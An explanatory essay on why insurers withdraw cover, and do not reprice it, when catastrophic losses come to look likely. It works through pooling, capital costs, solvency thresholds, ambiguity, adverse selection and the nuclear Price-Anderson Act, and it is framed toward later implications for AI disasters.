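# Why insurers withdraw from catastrophic risks when they come to look likely, and what this means for AI disasters

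## How insurance against rare, very large losses works

In an insurance contract, the policyholder pays a small, certain sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified loss if it happens. The idea of spreading risk is older than such contracts. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther, 1998) recounts that early merchants probably divided their goods among several boats or caravans so that one wreck or robbery could not ruin them. Most insurance today covers common, fairly modest losses, such as those from car accidents and house fires. A smaller part covers tail risks, which are losses that are unlikely in any one year but very large if they happen.

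Insurers sometimes cover a rare, very large loss for years at a low price, or without noticing that their policies cover it. Then a disaster or a new computer model makes the loss look more likely. According to elementary economics, the price of cover should rise, and often it does, but in some markets insurers have stopped offering cover altogether. *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry* (Kousky 2013) cites reports that businesses could not buy terrorism cover even at very high prices in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

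### Pooling and the premium

An insurer can promise a million dollars to someone who has paid it eleven thousand because it pools the risk, making the same promise to many people, few of whom will claim in the same year. Pooling relies on the law of large numbers. As the number of independent policies grows, the average claim per policy settles near its expected value. Kunreuther illustrates this with roulette, where a player loses on average a little over five cents per dollar bet. The average loss over ten thousand spins will be close to that figure, though no single spin loses that amount.

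Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, independently of the others. The expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) is $10,000 per policy, or $10 million for the whole pool, which is ten claims in an average year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far actual years stray from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1 claims, so the insurer pays between seven and thirteen claims in roughly three years out of four. An uninsured owner whose building burns down loses 100 times the expected loss on it, but even in a one-in-200-year event for the whole pool, the insurer pays about 19 claims, less than twice its expected loss.

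The one-in-200-year level is a real regulatory standard. The European Union's Solvency II rules, Kousky notes, set an insurer's yearly probability of insolvency at 0.5%. (One executive whom Kousky cites drew the consequence that, among 100 large insurers, about one would fail every two years.) To meet that standard the insurer in the example needs $19 million at hand. Premiums supply the first $10 million. The other $9 million is capital, money that the insurer's owners put up and may lose, and they want a yearly return on it. That gives the formula for the premium:

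**premium = expected loss + cost of capital × capital held against the risk**

If the owners want a 10% annual return (a round figure for illustration), the capital costs $0.9 million, and the premium comes to $10.9 million for the pool, or $10,900 per policy. The part of the premium above the expected loss is called the loading. In practice, the loading must also cover the insurer's expenses and its uncertainty about the numbers, both of which the formula leaves out.

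Now suppose a new study puts the chance of fire at 2%. The expected loss doubles to $20 million. The one-in-200-year level rises to 32 claims, so the insurer needs $12 million of capital instead of $9 million, and the premium per policy rises to $21,200, slightly less than double. A few owners will drop their cover, but on these figures the insurer has no reason to withdraw. A larger pool would lower the premium. Jaffee (2006), in *Commentary*, summarises a calculation by the insurance economist David Cummins in which the capital needed per policy falls towards zero as the number of independent policies grows.

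This depends on the losses being independent. If the same 1,000 policies all covered buildings on one floodplain, where a single flood with a 1% yearly chance would destroy every building, the expected loss would still be $10 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, and each further policy it sold there would make the bad year worse. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one event causes claims on many policies at once. The probability is also harder to estimate. A fire insurer with about ten claims a year will soon notice if its 1% estimate is wrong, but the floodplain's insurer could easily wait a century for its first flood. Kunreuther writes that estimating the average for losses of this kind with any confidence takes an extraordinarily long record of past disasters.

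Even a fire can cause losses for many policyholders at once. According to Kunreuther's history, the great New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurance companies out of business.

### From the policyholder to the investor

No single insurer wants to hold a billion dollars against one flood, so insurers pass on part of the risk by buying insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. *The market for catastrophe risk* says that without it, they would become "concentrated warehouses of catastrophic exposures". Unlike a local insurer, a reinsurer can cover floods in one country alongside storms in another, and so recover some of the benefit of pooling.

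Kunreuther describes a typical contract, known as excess-of-loss. The insurer bears the first $50 million of losses from any one disaster, the reinsurer bears the next $50 million, and the insurer bears anything above $100 million. If a storm causes $120 million of claims, the insurer pays $70 million and the reinsurer $50 million. Australia's Actuaries Institute estimates that reinsurance reduces the capital the country's insurers need to hold by between AUD 23 billion and AUD 70 billion. Part of every home or business premium there pays for this reinsurance.

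Reinsurers apply the same premium formula. In an example from ICMIF, an international federation of mutual and cooperative insurers, the expected loss and expenses stay fixed and only the volatility of the claims changes. Each dollar of volatility may require $1.20 of capital, so the price rises as volatility increases.

Investors back the reinsurers, some as shareholders and some as buyers of catastrophe bonds. A bond buyer puts the principal in a trust and earns an above-market rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the buyer loses some or all of the principal, and that money goes to pay claims. In an older study for the World Bank, Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul used data on about 250 of these bonds to estimate that the long-run price of taking on this risk was 2.69 times the expected loss, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times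 the expected loss*. The premium in the fire example above was only 1.09 times the expected loss.

This chain can absorb only so much loss, however. Each insurer and reinsurer sets a capacity, the most it is willing to lose in one disaster (Kunreuther's example is an insurer with a limit of $250 million for one zone). The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser point out that cover may become unavailable or excessively expensive if a loss is large enough to strain all the reinsurers together. A reinsurer's decisions can also affect policyholders who have never dealt with it. If it stops covering some cause of loss, the insurer must either bear that loss from its own capital or stop covering it too, in which case policyholders find out at renewal.

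### Ways of leaving a market

The literature does not always distinguish between the ways insurers retreat. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) treats sharp premium increases, large deductibles and outright withdrawal as one market failure. This is reasonable if the concern is whether households can rebuild after a disaster, since any of the three may leave them unable to. It is less helpful for explaining what insurers do, because the formula predicts higher premiums but not a refusal to sell.

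Withdrawal here means refusing cover, excluding a risk from it or not renewing it. Repricing means continuing to offer cover on new terms, usually at a much higher premium. Insurers retreat in several ways, some much easier to observe than others.

| Form | What the insurer does | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Renews the policy but removes a named cause of loss | The policy wording; in the United States, also the forms that insurers file with state regulators |
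| Non-renewal | Lets the policy run out and offers no new one | Insurers' announcements; growing numbers of customers at insurers of last resort |
| Cancellation after notice | Ends cover before the policy's term is over, after a warning period in the contract | The notice and the date on which it takes effect |
| Lower limits | Caps its payment at a smaller sum, or leaves more of each loss to the policyholder through a larger deductible | The policy's stated limits and deductible, even if the premium has not moved |
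| A price no one pays | Quotes a premium above what buyers will accept | A low take-up rate, meaning the share of possible buyers who buy |

Non-renewal is often public. In February 2010, the insurer Farmers announced that over 10,000 of its customers on the Alabama coast would lose their policies, one of several such announcements that Kousky collects. People who lose coverage this way often turn to an insurer of last resort, a public or industry-funded body that covers those whom ordinary insurers refuse, so the size of these bodies is a rough measure of how many other insurers have left. An exclusion is easier to miss because the policy renews under the same name, perhaps for the same premium, and the holder may not discover the exclusion until there is a claim.

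Lowering the maximum payment can amount to either repricing or withdrawal, depending on the size of the cut. A cut of a tenth changes the terms of the cover, while an insurer that cuts its maximum by nine-tenths has mostly left the market, even if it still sells policies.

Insurers sometimes offer cover at a price no one will pay, which is the hardest case to observe because it leaves so little evidence. After the Japanese earthquake of 2011, Kousky reports, the large reinsurer Munich Re explained that it had not sold more reinsurance to the companies exposed to the earthquake because there was no demand at the price it thought necessary. Munich Re was formally offering cover, but an outsider looking at the volume of business would have seen very little and could not have told whether the sellers or the buyers had declined. Kunreuther allows for this by distinguishing a risk that insurers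 can assess and price from one that is worth their while to cover. A risk may be insurable in the first sense and still go without cover, because no premium both attracts enough buyers and meets the insurer's costs.

The premium alone can also be a misleading measure of repricing. Froot and O'Connell, economists who studied the reinsurance market, treat the price of a contract as the ratio of the premium to the expected loss. In the fire example, the premium rises from $10,900 to $21,200, but this ratio falls slightly, from 1.09 to 1.06, because the expected loss doubles. When the ratio jumps, insurers are charging more for each dollar of expected loss, which a corrected probability alone cannot explain.

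### Cover that nobody sold

Counting policies before and after a disaster is an unreliable way to measure withdrawal, because many policies do not state everything they cover. Covington's *the noise about silent cyber insurance coverage* (2020) explains that "all risk" policies, for example, cover every cause of the relevant kind of loss unless the wording specifically excludes it. When a new cause of loss appears, such a policy covers it from the first day, even though no one at the insurer has thought about it. Cover for a risk that the policy neither names nor excludes is called silent cover, and the insurer has charged nothing for it. Affirmative cover is granted expressly, with stated limits. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has called silent cover "non-affirmative". In *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), it told its underwriters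 that each policy must now either affirm the cover or exclude it.

Silent cover makes a market look healthier than it is. Nearly every business appears to be protected at no extra charge, but insurers have neither collected premiums for the risk nor set aside capital for it, and the two sides may well disagree about whether it is covered at all. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long study of insurance for AI, claims then exceed what the premiums assumed, and insurers and policyholders go to court over what the policy wording means. Because the risk is scattered over many lines of business, managers cannot see how much of it the insurer holds, and nobody at the company becomes expert in it.

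This makes an exclusion harder to interpret. If an insurer removes a risk from its ordinary policies and nobody will insure it separately, that is withdrawal, although buyers have lost cover that no insurer knowingly sold them. If the insurer or a competitor then offers separate cover for a stated premium, the two steps together amount to raising the price of that cover from zero. Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced cover, but they also call them "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". Which description fits depends on what insurers offer afterwards, and one usually cannot know that at the time of the exclusion.

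### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that insurers tend to withdraw cover instead of repricing it when an event or a new model makes a very large loss look likely. The claim would be weaker if insurers kept offering the cover at a higher price, with limits high enough to matter, and buyers took it. It would also be weaker if insurers withdrew but returned within a few annual renewals without public support.

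Having little evidence about a large, new risk does not by itself stop insurers from covering it. Jaffee points out that they insured telecommunications satellites from the first launch, with no record of past losses.

Some cases will be hard to judge. Where a regulator holds premiums down, an insurer that leaves may well have been willing to stay at a price it could not legally charge, so its departure is weak evidence for the claim. A large disaster may also change insurers' view of the risk, and it uses up their capital. Either effect can raise prices and reduce the supply of cover. Kousky warns that the two are difficult to tell apart and that there is very little research on separating them. Timing helps somewhat, because high prices tend to attract new money, which should ease a shortage of capital. If insurers are still shedding the risk many years later, a lasting change in their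 view of it is the better explanation.

The requirement that insurers return without public support exists because of markets like Hawaii's. The state set up its own insurance programme after Hurricane Iniki in 1992, and by 2000 private companies were writing hurricane policies themselves again. Kousky treats this as a success for temporary intervention, and it seems to have been one. It is less clear as evidence about insurers, because they took about eight years to return and the state covered the people they had left in the meantime.

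## Why higher perceived risk can end a market instead of raising its price

In the fire example, doubling the chance of a loss slightly less than doubled the premium, and the insurer had no reason to stop selling. That result depended on four conditions that tail risks often fail to meet: the losses were independent, the insurer could raise capital at a steady price, everyone agreed on the probability, and no owner knew more about a building than the insurer did. When one of these conditions fails, cover may disappear, and economists have explained how this could happen in each case. The explanations are compatible, but some are much better supported than others.

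### Solvency thresholds

Underwriters may refuse a risk even when the premium exceeds its expected cost, because they worry about ruin as well as expected profit. *A Theory of Capacity and the Insurance of Catastrophe Risks (Part II)* (Stone, 1973) is a standard source for this view, and *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) summarises the two constraints that Stone attributes to insurers. A stability constraint keeps certain financial ratios within bounds. American regulators, for instance, use the ratio of premiums to surplus (the insurer's own capital) as an early warning, and may look more closely at a company whose ratio exceeds 3. Under a survival constraint, an insurer accepts a new risk only if its probability of insolvency would stay below a set maximum with that risk added to its portfolio.

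The European limit of 0.5% a year is a survival constraint. The earlier example of the floodplain insurer shows how it affects a tail risk. The insurer has 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and a single flood would destroy every insured building. The insurer holds just enough money to pay its claims in 99.5% of years, and capital costs 10% a year.

Suppose the flood has a 0.4% chance of happening in any year. There are no claims in 99.6% of years, so the insurer meets the standard without holding any capital, and the premium is just the expected loss of $4,000 per policy. Then a new model raises the estimated chance to 0.6%. Now only 99.4% of years have no flood, which falls short of the standard, so the insurer has to be able to pay the whole $1 billion. The expected-loss part of the premiums supplies $6 million of this, and capital supplies the other $994 million, which costs $99.4 million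 a year. The premium rises 26-fold to $105,400 per policy, although the expected loss has risen by only half.

Few owners would pay $105,400 a year against an expected loss of $6,000, so to an outsider the insurer would seem to have left the market, even though it has only applied the formula. With $300 million of capital, it could also shrink by covering roughly 300 of the buildings and declining to renew the other 700, which its customers would see as withdrawal.

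The jump occurs because a 99.5% standard measures the loss at a single point in the range of outcomes and excludes everything beyond it, so a 0.4% chance of a billion-dollar loss counts as zero. The alternative is to average the losses over the worst 0.5% of outcomes. At a 0.4% chance of flood, four-fifths of those outcomes are floods and one-fifth are dry years, so the average is $800 million. At 0.6%, they are all floods, and the average is $1 billion.

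| Yearly chance of flood | Money needed, 99.5% level | Premium per policy | Money needed, average of worst 0.5% | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | None | $4,000 | $800 million | $83,600 |
| 0.6% | $1,000 million | $105,400 | $1,000 million | $105,400 |

An averaging rule removes the jump, but it makes cover expensive from the start. The insurer would have charged about 21 times the expected loss even when the flood looked very unlikely, and many of the owners would never have bought a policy. So the cut-off can explain both why cover was cheap beforehand and why it suddenly disappeared.

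The rule explains withdrawals best for an insurer whose survival depends on one event. A company with many other risks already holds capital against them, and the flood adds to its capital needs more gradually. Companies also set their limits at different probabilities, so they need not all reach them at once. Even a better rule might not change behaviour much if managers have their own reasons to fear ruin. Greenwald and Stiglitz, economists whom Kunreuther and colleagues cite, argue that insolvency badly damages a manager's career, and that managers cannot spread this risk as shareholders can by owning shares in many companies.

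### Capital that is slow to return

A disaster can push an insurer against its survival constraint even if nobody changes the estimate of the risk, because paying the claims uses up capital. New capital can be slow to arrive, even though insurers have no factories to rebuild and high premiums make the business attractive. In the period studied in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles* (Gron and Lucas, 1998), American property and liability insurers went through three spells of high prices and restricted supply, in 1969–70, 1975–76 and 1985–86.

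*Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) compares two explanations of cycles in property-casualty insurance. The first attributes them largely to institutional delays and reporting practices, which would mean that profit margins have no systematic relation to capacity. The second holds that insurers cannot cheaply replace lost capital, so margins should rise when capacity is low. A companion article, *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994), uses industry figures for 1949–90 and supports the second explanation.

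The usual references for the theory are Gron and the economist Ralph Winter, whose main paper on it is *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1994). *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* summarises the theory as saying that the cost of replacing capital, together with insurers' limited liability, puts a kink in the supply curve for insurance. Insurers sell at the ordinary price up to the amount their existing capital can support. Beyond that amount they need outside money, which costs more, and the price climbs steeply. A large loss reduces their capital, so the climb starts at a smaller amount of insurance, and customers who used to pay the ordinary price face a much higher one.

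Under the premium formula, premiums rise most for tail risks when investors want a higher return. Suppose that after a bad year they want 20% instead of 10%. The premium in the original fire example rises from $10,900 to $11,800, or about 8%. The premium for the flood with a 0.6% chance nearly doubles, from $105,400 to $204,800, because almost all of it pays for capital. An insurer that is short of money and can choose among its lines of business therefore has good reason to keep insuring the fires and stop insuring the flood.

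The weak point in this argument is the claim that outside capital is expensive. Gron and Lucas tested it by looking at how share prices reacted when insurers announced new share issues. A company's share price usually falls after such an announcement, since investors suspect that managers sell shares when they think the shares are overvalued. For industrial firms the fall averages 2–3%, a loss in market value equal to about a fifth of the cash that a typical issue raises. Across 113 announcements by insurers, Gron and Lucas found an average fall of only 1.1%, so investors do not appear to have treated insurers unusually harshly. Yet insurers raised little outside capital. New shares and bonds were equivalent to 13% of the increase in their net worth in 1970, 4% in 1976 and about 34% in 1985. The rest came mainly from later profits.

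Gron and Lucas offer two possible explanations for the puzzle. Raising capital may have been expensive for the companies that chose not to try, whose costs nobody can observe. Or premiums may have risen because insurers learned that future claims would be higher, and the same news reduced their capital. They doubt that new information fully explains what happened, since insurers also rationed cover in those years. Each episode lasted only about two years, so a shortage of capital is a poor explanation for insurers staying out of a market for ten years.

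Cover could stay unavailable even if the insurance industry as a whole had plenty of capital. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that insurers may decline to cover catastrophes or to share the risk through reinsurance, although together they could carry it comfortably. This can happen if the losses have heavy tails (extreme outcomes are not vanishingly rare) and the insurers have limited liability.

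In a simple example, several insurers each have $150 million of capital, and each can take on an independent risk with a 0.3% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. An insurer on its own has a 0.3% chance of failing each year. If two insurers split both risks equally, either disaster costs each of them $500 million, so both fail if either disaster happens, and the probability of failure doubles to 0.6%. With six members it reaches 1.8%. When a seventh joins, each member's share of a loss falls to $143 million, which it can survive. The members then fail only if two disasters happen in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.02%. Pooling makes seven insurers safer but makes smaller groups more likely to fail, so no insurer wants to go first.

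Ibragimov and colleagues conclude that a central agency may be useful simply because it can get everyone to join at once. However, the trap only partly explains why insurers withdraw. It explains how a market can stay empty, but insurers in an established market have already solved the coordination problem, and global reinsurers are themselves large pools of this sort. A working market could fall back into the trap only if new information made the possible loss much larger relative to the reinsurers' capital.

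### What insurers charge when experts disagree

The calculations so far used a known probability, but insurers often become less sure of the probability after a disaster or a new model. Between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, Kunreuther, the psychologist Robin Hogarth and others studied how this uncertainty affects prices. They described imaginary risks to insurance professionals and asked each one what premium to charge if all experts agreed on the probability, and what premium to charge if the experts disagreed widely. The best estimate of the probability was the same in both cases, so any difference in price measures the respondents' aversion to ambiguity.

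In the survey of actuaries, 463 of 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society gave usable responses. One question concerned a manufacturer that would sell 100,000 computer parts under warranty, each costing $100 to repair. In one version the parts failed independently, and in another they all failed together or not at all. The figures below are the median premium when the probability was ambiguous divided by the median premium when it was known, calculated from the results that Kunreuther and colleagues report.

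| | 0.1% chance of failure | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| All parts fail together | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Ambiguity is costly mainly where a loss is both unlikely and common to all policies, which is close to the definition of a tail risk with accumulation. This makes some sense, because if the parts fail together, an insurer that misjudges the probability has misjudged it for the entire $10 million and can't count on luck evening out. However, each of these medians is based on only 14 to 22 actuaries.

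Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, gave less extreme answers. The researchers wrote to 190 randomly chosen companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. One scenario was an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. When both the probability and the loss were well established, the average answer implied a premium of about $17,500. Disagreement about the probability alone raised this to $27,000, and uncertainty about the size of the loss alone (anywhere from nothing to $2 million) raised it to $24,400. With both kinds of uncertainty, the premium was $32,300, or 1.8 times the $17,500 premium. The multiple was 1.5 for a factory exposed to earthquakes and 1.7 for an unnamed peril.

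A third group, underwriters of reinsurance and of unusual risks, showed the same pattern, with multiples between 1.4 and 2.0. Only 123 of the 1,390 people approached gave valid answers, so this is the weakest of the surveys.

These loadings can accumulate as a risk passes from actuary to underwriter to reinsurer. One actuary's notes on a questionnaire show how a loading is added. For a $100,000 loss with an agreed 35% probability, the actuary multiplied the two figures and asked for $35,000. For the ambiguous version, the actuary multiplied by a further 1.25, labelled "Conf factor", and asked for $43,750. An underwriter who receives the second figure may not know that it already contains a margin for doubt, and may well add another.

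Even so, most of the evidence is about prices. A premium of roughly three times the expected loss, as for the storage tank, is high but not prohibitive, and the long-run price of catastrophe bonds mentioned earlier was not much lower. The respondents were filling in forms about imaginary risks with no money at stake, and they were expected to give a number, which left little room for refusing. Six actuaries still returned the form saying they would not insure the risk at all, and all six had questionnaires that included ambiguous probabilities.

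When a risk comes to look more likely, ambiguity can explain withdrawal only if experts also come to disagree more. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) found, in experiments on professional actuaries and others, that aversion to ambiguity weakened as the probability of loss rose, and the table above shows the same pattern. A study that moved everyone's estimate from 1% to 10% and left them equally unsure should therefore reduce the ambiguity loading as a share of the premium. Greater disagreement is plausible after a disaster of a kind nobody had modelled, but less so after a better model of a familiar hazard.

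Because so few reinsurers had answered the survey, the researchers also interviewed some. The reinsurers said they would probably still cover a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, though they might charge more. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that something important was being withheld or doubted the quality of the information they had been given. The results were preliminary, but they suggest that reinsurers are more likely to withdraw because they distrust their information than because experts openly disagree.

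### What the buyer knows, and what everyone knows

When these surveys took place, few American insurers would cover underground tanks for petrol and chemicals. There were about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and the federal environmental agency estimated that at least a quarter were corroded and leaking. Cleaning up after a leak could cost anywhere from $7,500 to more than $1 million. The president of an insurance consultancy told Congress that "it is an unknown risk and we really don't know what to expect".

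If owners know the condition of their tanks better than insurers do, the market can unravel through adverse selection, the tendency of people with the highest risks to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose four owners face a possible loss of $100,000, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each knows their own risk and would pay up to 15% more than their expected loss. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges them all the average expected loss, $25,000. The two safest owners would pay at most $11,500 and $23,000, so they drop out. The remaining two have an average expected loss of $35,000, so the insurer raises its price to that amount. The owner with the 30% risk would pay at most $34,500 and leaves too, so the insurer's only remaining customer is the owner with the 40% risk.

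Nathaniel Hendren tested a version of this idea in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013), on Americans whom insurers turn down for life, disability or long-term care insurance because of their medical history. Hendren used surveys in which people estimated their own chances of various misfortunes, and found that those with conditions that lead to rejection had more private information about their risk, which an insurer couldn't observe, than the people insurers accepted. An insurance pool for them might attract too few low-risk people to cover its claims at any premium. This is good evidence that private information can lead insurers to refuse cover instead of charging a high price. It applies less well to hurricanes and earthquakes, because a homeowner rarely knows more about the chance of one than the insurer's modellers do. Adverse selection is a better explanation where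 the danger comes from the policyholder's own operations and an outsider can't easily inspect them.

As a remedy, Kunreuther and colleagues recommend testing the tanks, and a test cost around $1,000 per tank at the time. Testing lets the owner of a sound tank buy cheaper cover, but if the test finds a leak, the owner can no longer insure against discovering it.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is the classic analysis of this kind of problem. Hirshleifer imagines a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 units next year, with 60% probability, or 80 units, with 40% probability. They can trade claims on next year's corn but cannot grow more of it. A person who secretly learns which harvest is coming can make a large profit by selling claims on the harvest that will not happen. If everyone learns it at once,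 prices adjust, but each person ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, so the expected benefit to the community is zero.

The news is worthless in that example because people who are all alike have no reason to insure one another. If their fortunes differ, early news harms them by preventing them from insuring one another, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose a river floods exactly one of two towns each year, with equal probability, and causes $10 million of damage. Before they know which town will flood, both would gladly agree to split the cost, so that each pays $5 million for certain. If they learn from a reliable forecast which town will flood before they sign, the town that will stay dry has no reason to agree.

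Most news about tail risks is far less definite. If the yearly chance of a flood goes from 0.4% to 0.6%, nearly all the risk remains to be shared, but the owners can no longer insure against the news itself. Property insurance contracts usually run for a year, so a household whose building turns out to be in a more dangerous place than anyone thought will face higher premiums for as long as it stays, and probably a lower sale price if it leaves. Annual policies don't cover those losses. A contract signed before the news and lasting for decades could have, if an insurer had been willing to write one.

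But Hirshleifer also argues that public information has social value once people can choose what to produce, because they can move their investments to where they will pay off. A better flood map may hurt people who already own houses on the floodplain and still be worth having, because builders can use it to build elsewhere.

### When there is too little left to insure

What a certain forecast does all at once, a rising probability does gradually. A standard approximation, due to the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, gives the most that a cautious buyer would pay over and above the expected loss. For a loss of size L with probability p it is:

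**extra willingness to pay ≈ ½ × risk aversion × p(1 − p) × L²**

The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches zero or one. If a loss is certain, the buyer has no uncertainty to remove, and buying a policy only means paying for the damage in advance, plus the insurer's expenses.

Suppose a buyer facing a 50% chance of losing $100,000 would pay $10,000 more than the expected loss for insurance, and the insurer needs a loading of 10% of the expected loss.

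| Probability | Expected loss | Most the buyer will pay above it | Loading the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $400 | $100 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $3,600 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 75% | $75,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $3,600 | $9,000 |

When the probability of a loss is above 75%, the buyer and the insurer can't agree on a price. This explains why nobody sells cover for a tank that is already leaking, but it explains little about tail risks. As the probability rises from 1% to 10%, the amount that the buyer will pay above the expected loss rises ninefold. If the perceived probability of a catastrophe rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, or even to 5%, buyers should want insurance more than before. Insurers that withdraw at such probabilities must have some other reason.

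The loading a market can bear depends on how much buyers will pay above the expected loss. If the floodplain's owners are as averse to risk as the buyer in the table, by the same formula they would pay about $23,900 above the expected loss to insure a $1 million building at a 0.6% chance of flood, but the insurer needs $99,400 above it. At 0.4%, the insurer needed no loading and the owners would have paid up to $15,900, so the capital rule determines whether there is a market. The formula is a rough approximation for losses that would wipe out most of a family's wealth, and the amount owners would really pay could be much higher. But some buyers have less reason to insure than the formula assumes. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that people and businesses without cover may declare bankruptcy after a disaster or rely on federal help, and either option makes expensive insurance less worth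 buying.

Buyers may also doubt that the insurer could pay. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models a market in which customers know that everyone will claim at the same time. At low prices, demand can then rise as the price rises, probably because cheap policies bring in too little money to pay everyone after the disaster. Cutting the price therefore fails to win customers back, and a market with no insurance can be a stable outcome in the model. The result is theoretical and assumes fairly sophisticated customers, which seems more realistic for companies buying reinsurance than for households.

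### Risks that insurers had not recognised

All these explanations assume that insurers knew about the risk, charged for it and then changed their minds. Trout (2025) gives a different explanation in an appendix to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which examines how insurers have priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout concludes that insurers competently price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but cannot measure well, but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", risks that never entered their calculations.

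The main measure is the loss ratio, claims paid as a percentage of premiums earned. Insurers typically aim for 40–60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had more claims than they expected, and one below 40% suggests that they may have charged too much. The clearest comparison comes from COVID-19. Life insurers, which include epidemics in their models, came through it fairly well, according to Trout. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

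If this is right, insurers may withdraw for reasons that have little to do with probability, and an exclusion may only be the first step toward charging for silent cover, which had been free.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues in the same article for compulsory insurance of AI developers, so he has an interest in showing that insurers are good at this, though the article states that the company did not fund the research. The more serious problem is that a loss ratio covers only the policies insurers sold. If insurers price the first part of a loss well and leave the catastrophic part out of their policies, their loss ratios will look excellent, but the public will still have no cover for a catastrophe. Trout concedes much of this. He notes that cyber insurance owes some of its profits to extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophic scenarios, and that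 limits protect nuclear insurers from the very largest losses.

It is also hard to say, except in hindsight, which risks insurers had failed to recognise. Many of the business interruption insurers believed that they had excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. An insurer that tries to exclude a risk has in some sense recognised it, even if it worded the exclusion badly. Terrorism is ambiguous too, because attacks before 2001 had cost insurers hundreds of millions of dollars without prompting much reaction. "Recognised" would be a more useful category if it meant something one can check in advance, such as whether the insurer had a model of the risk or a specific charge for it in the premium.

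The two readings can both apply, because Trout's distinction concerns how an insurer comes to notice a risk, while solvency rules, ambiguity and the other factors concern what it does afterwards. For example, an insurer might remove silent cover because it had never charged for it, then work out the correct premium and find that capital costs make that premium higher than anyone will pay.

The market before the news offers the best evidence of whether insurers left because the risk looked higher or only to correct an earlier mistake of covering it for free. If they had expressly covered the risk and charged for it over many years, they can't have left to correct a zero price. If their policies had covered it only by not excluding it, the test is what replaces that cover. A correction should lead within a few renewals to policies that expressly cover the risk, with limits close to the old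 ones. Suppose a policy used to cover a $100 million factory in full without mentioning some peril, and the only separate policy on sale afterwards pays up to $5 million. The earlier mistake explains why the owner now has to pay for the $5 million of cover, but not why nobody will sell the other $95 million.

The trigger for a withdrawal also helps identify its cause, because a new risk model, unlike a disaster, changes insurers' beliefs without draining their capital. If insurers withdrew abruptly after a new model came out, even though they had paid no unusual claims and were already charging for the risk, lost capital would not easily explain the withdrawal, and neither would an earlier failure to consider the risk. More likely causes would be solvency thresholds, ambiguity, or a regulator's refusal to allow the higher premium.

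## Nuclear power: a market that needed a legal limit before it could start

American insurers had to decide how much nuclear risk to take before there had been any commercial accidents to learn from. In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build and run reactors, but one bad accident could bring more claims than an electricity company could pay. Trout writes that utilities largely stayed out because they couldn't get affordable insurance. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress recognised that the risk of extraordinary liability would make cover prohibitively expensive and thwart the new industry.

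Insurers pooled their capacity and offered up to $60 million of liability cover for each plant, but the official estimate of the possible damage was more than a hundred times larger. That estimate came from the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which examined the worst possible accident at a reactor with a thermal output of 500 megawatts. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the results as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. A 1965 update raised the property damage estimate to $17 billion.

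The commission considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but it had no proper calculation of the probability. Insurers knew roughly how large the loss could be but had little idea how often to expect it. To be able to pay $7 billion, an insurer would have needed that much capital. At the 10% return assumed in the earlier examples, this would have cost $700 million a year, and there were very few reactors to spread that cost over.

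### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The Act channels liability, which means the operator's insurance pays for a nuclear accident whoever caused it, so a manufacturer whose faulty pump starts a meltdown does not need its own nuclear policy. Channelling also reduces accumulation risk, because insurers would otherwise have covered the same accident several times, through the operator, the builder and the suppliers.

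Operators had to buy as much liability insurance as the market would sell, which was $60 million from a pool of insurers. The government promised to pay up to $500 million in losses above that. A government promise to pay losses above an agreed level is called a backstop (Congress later created one for terrorism). The Act also capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, about 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740.

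The cap helped utilities more than insurers. An insurer can limit its payments in the policy, and the pool had already done so. A utility has no contract with the people who live near its plant, so only a law could limit what it might owe them. The insurers had offered to sell coverage for the first $60 million of liability and nothing above it. Congress accepted that limit and passed a law that made $60 million of coverage enough for a utility to start building.

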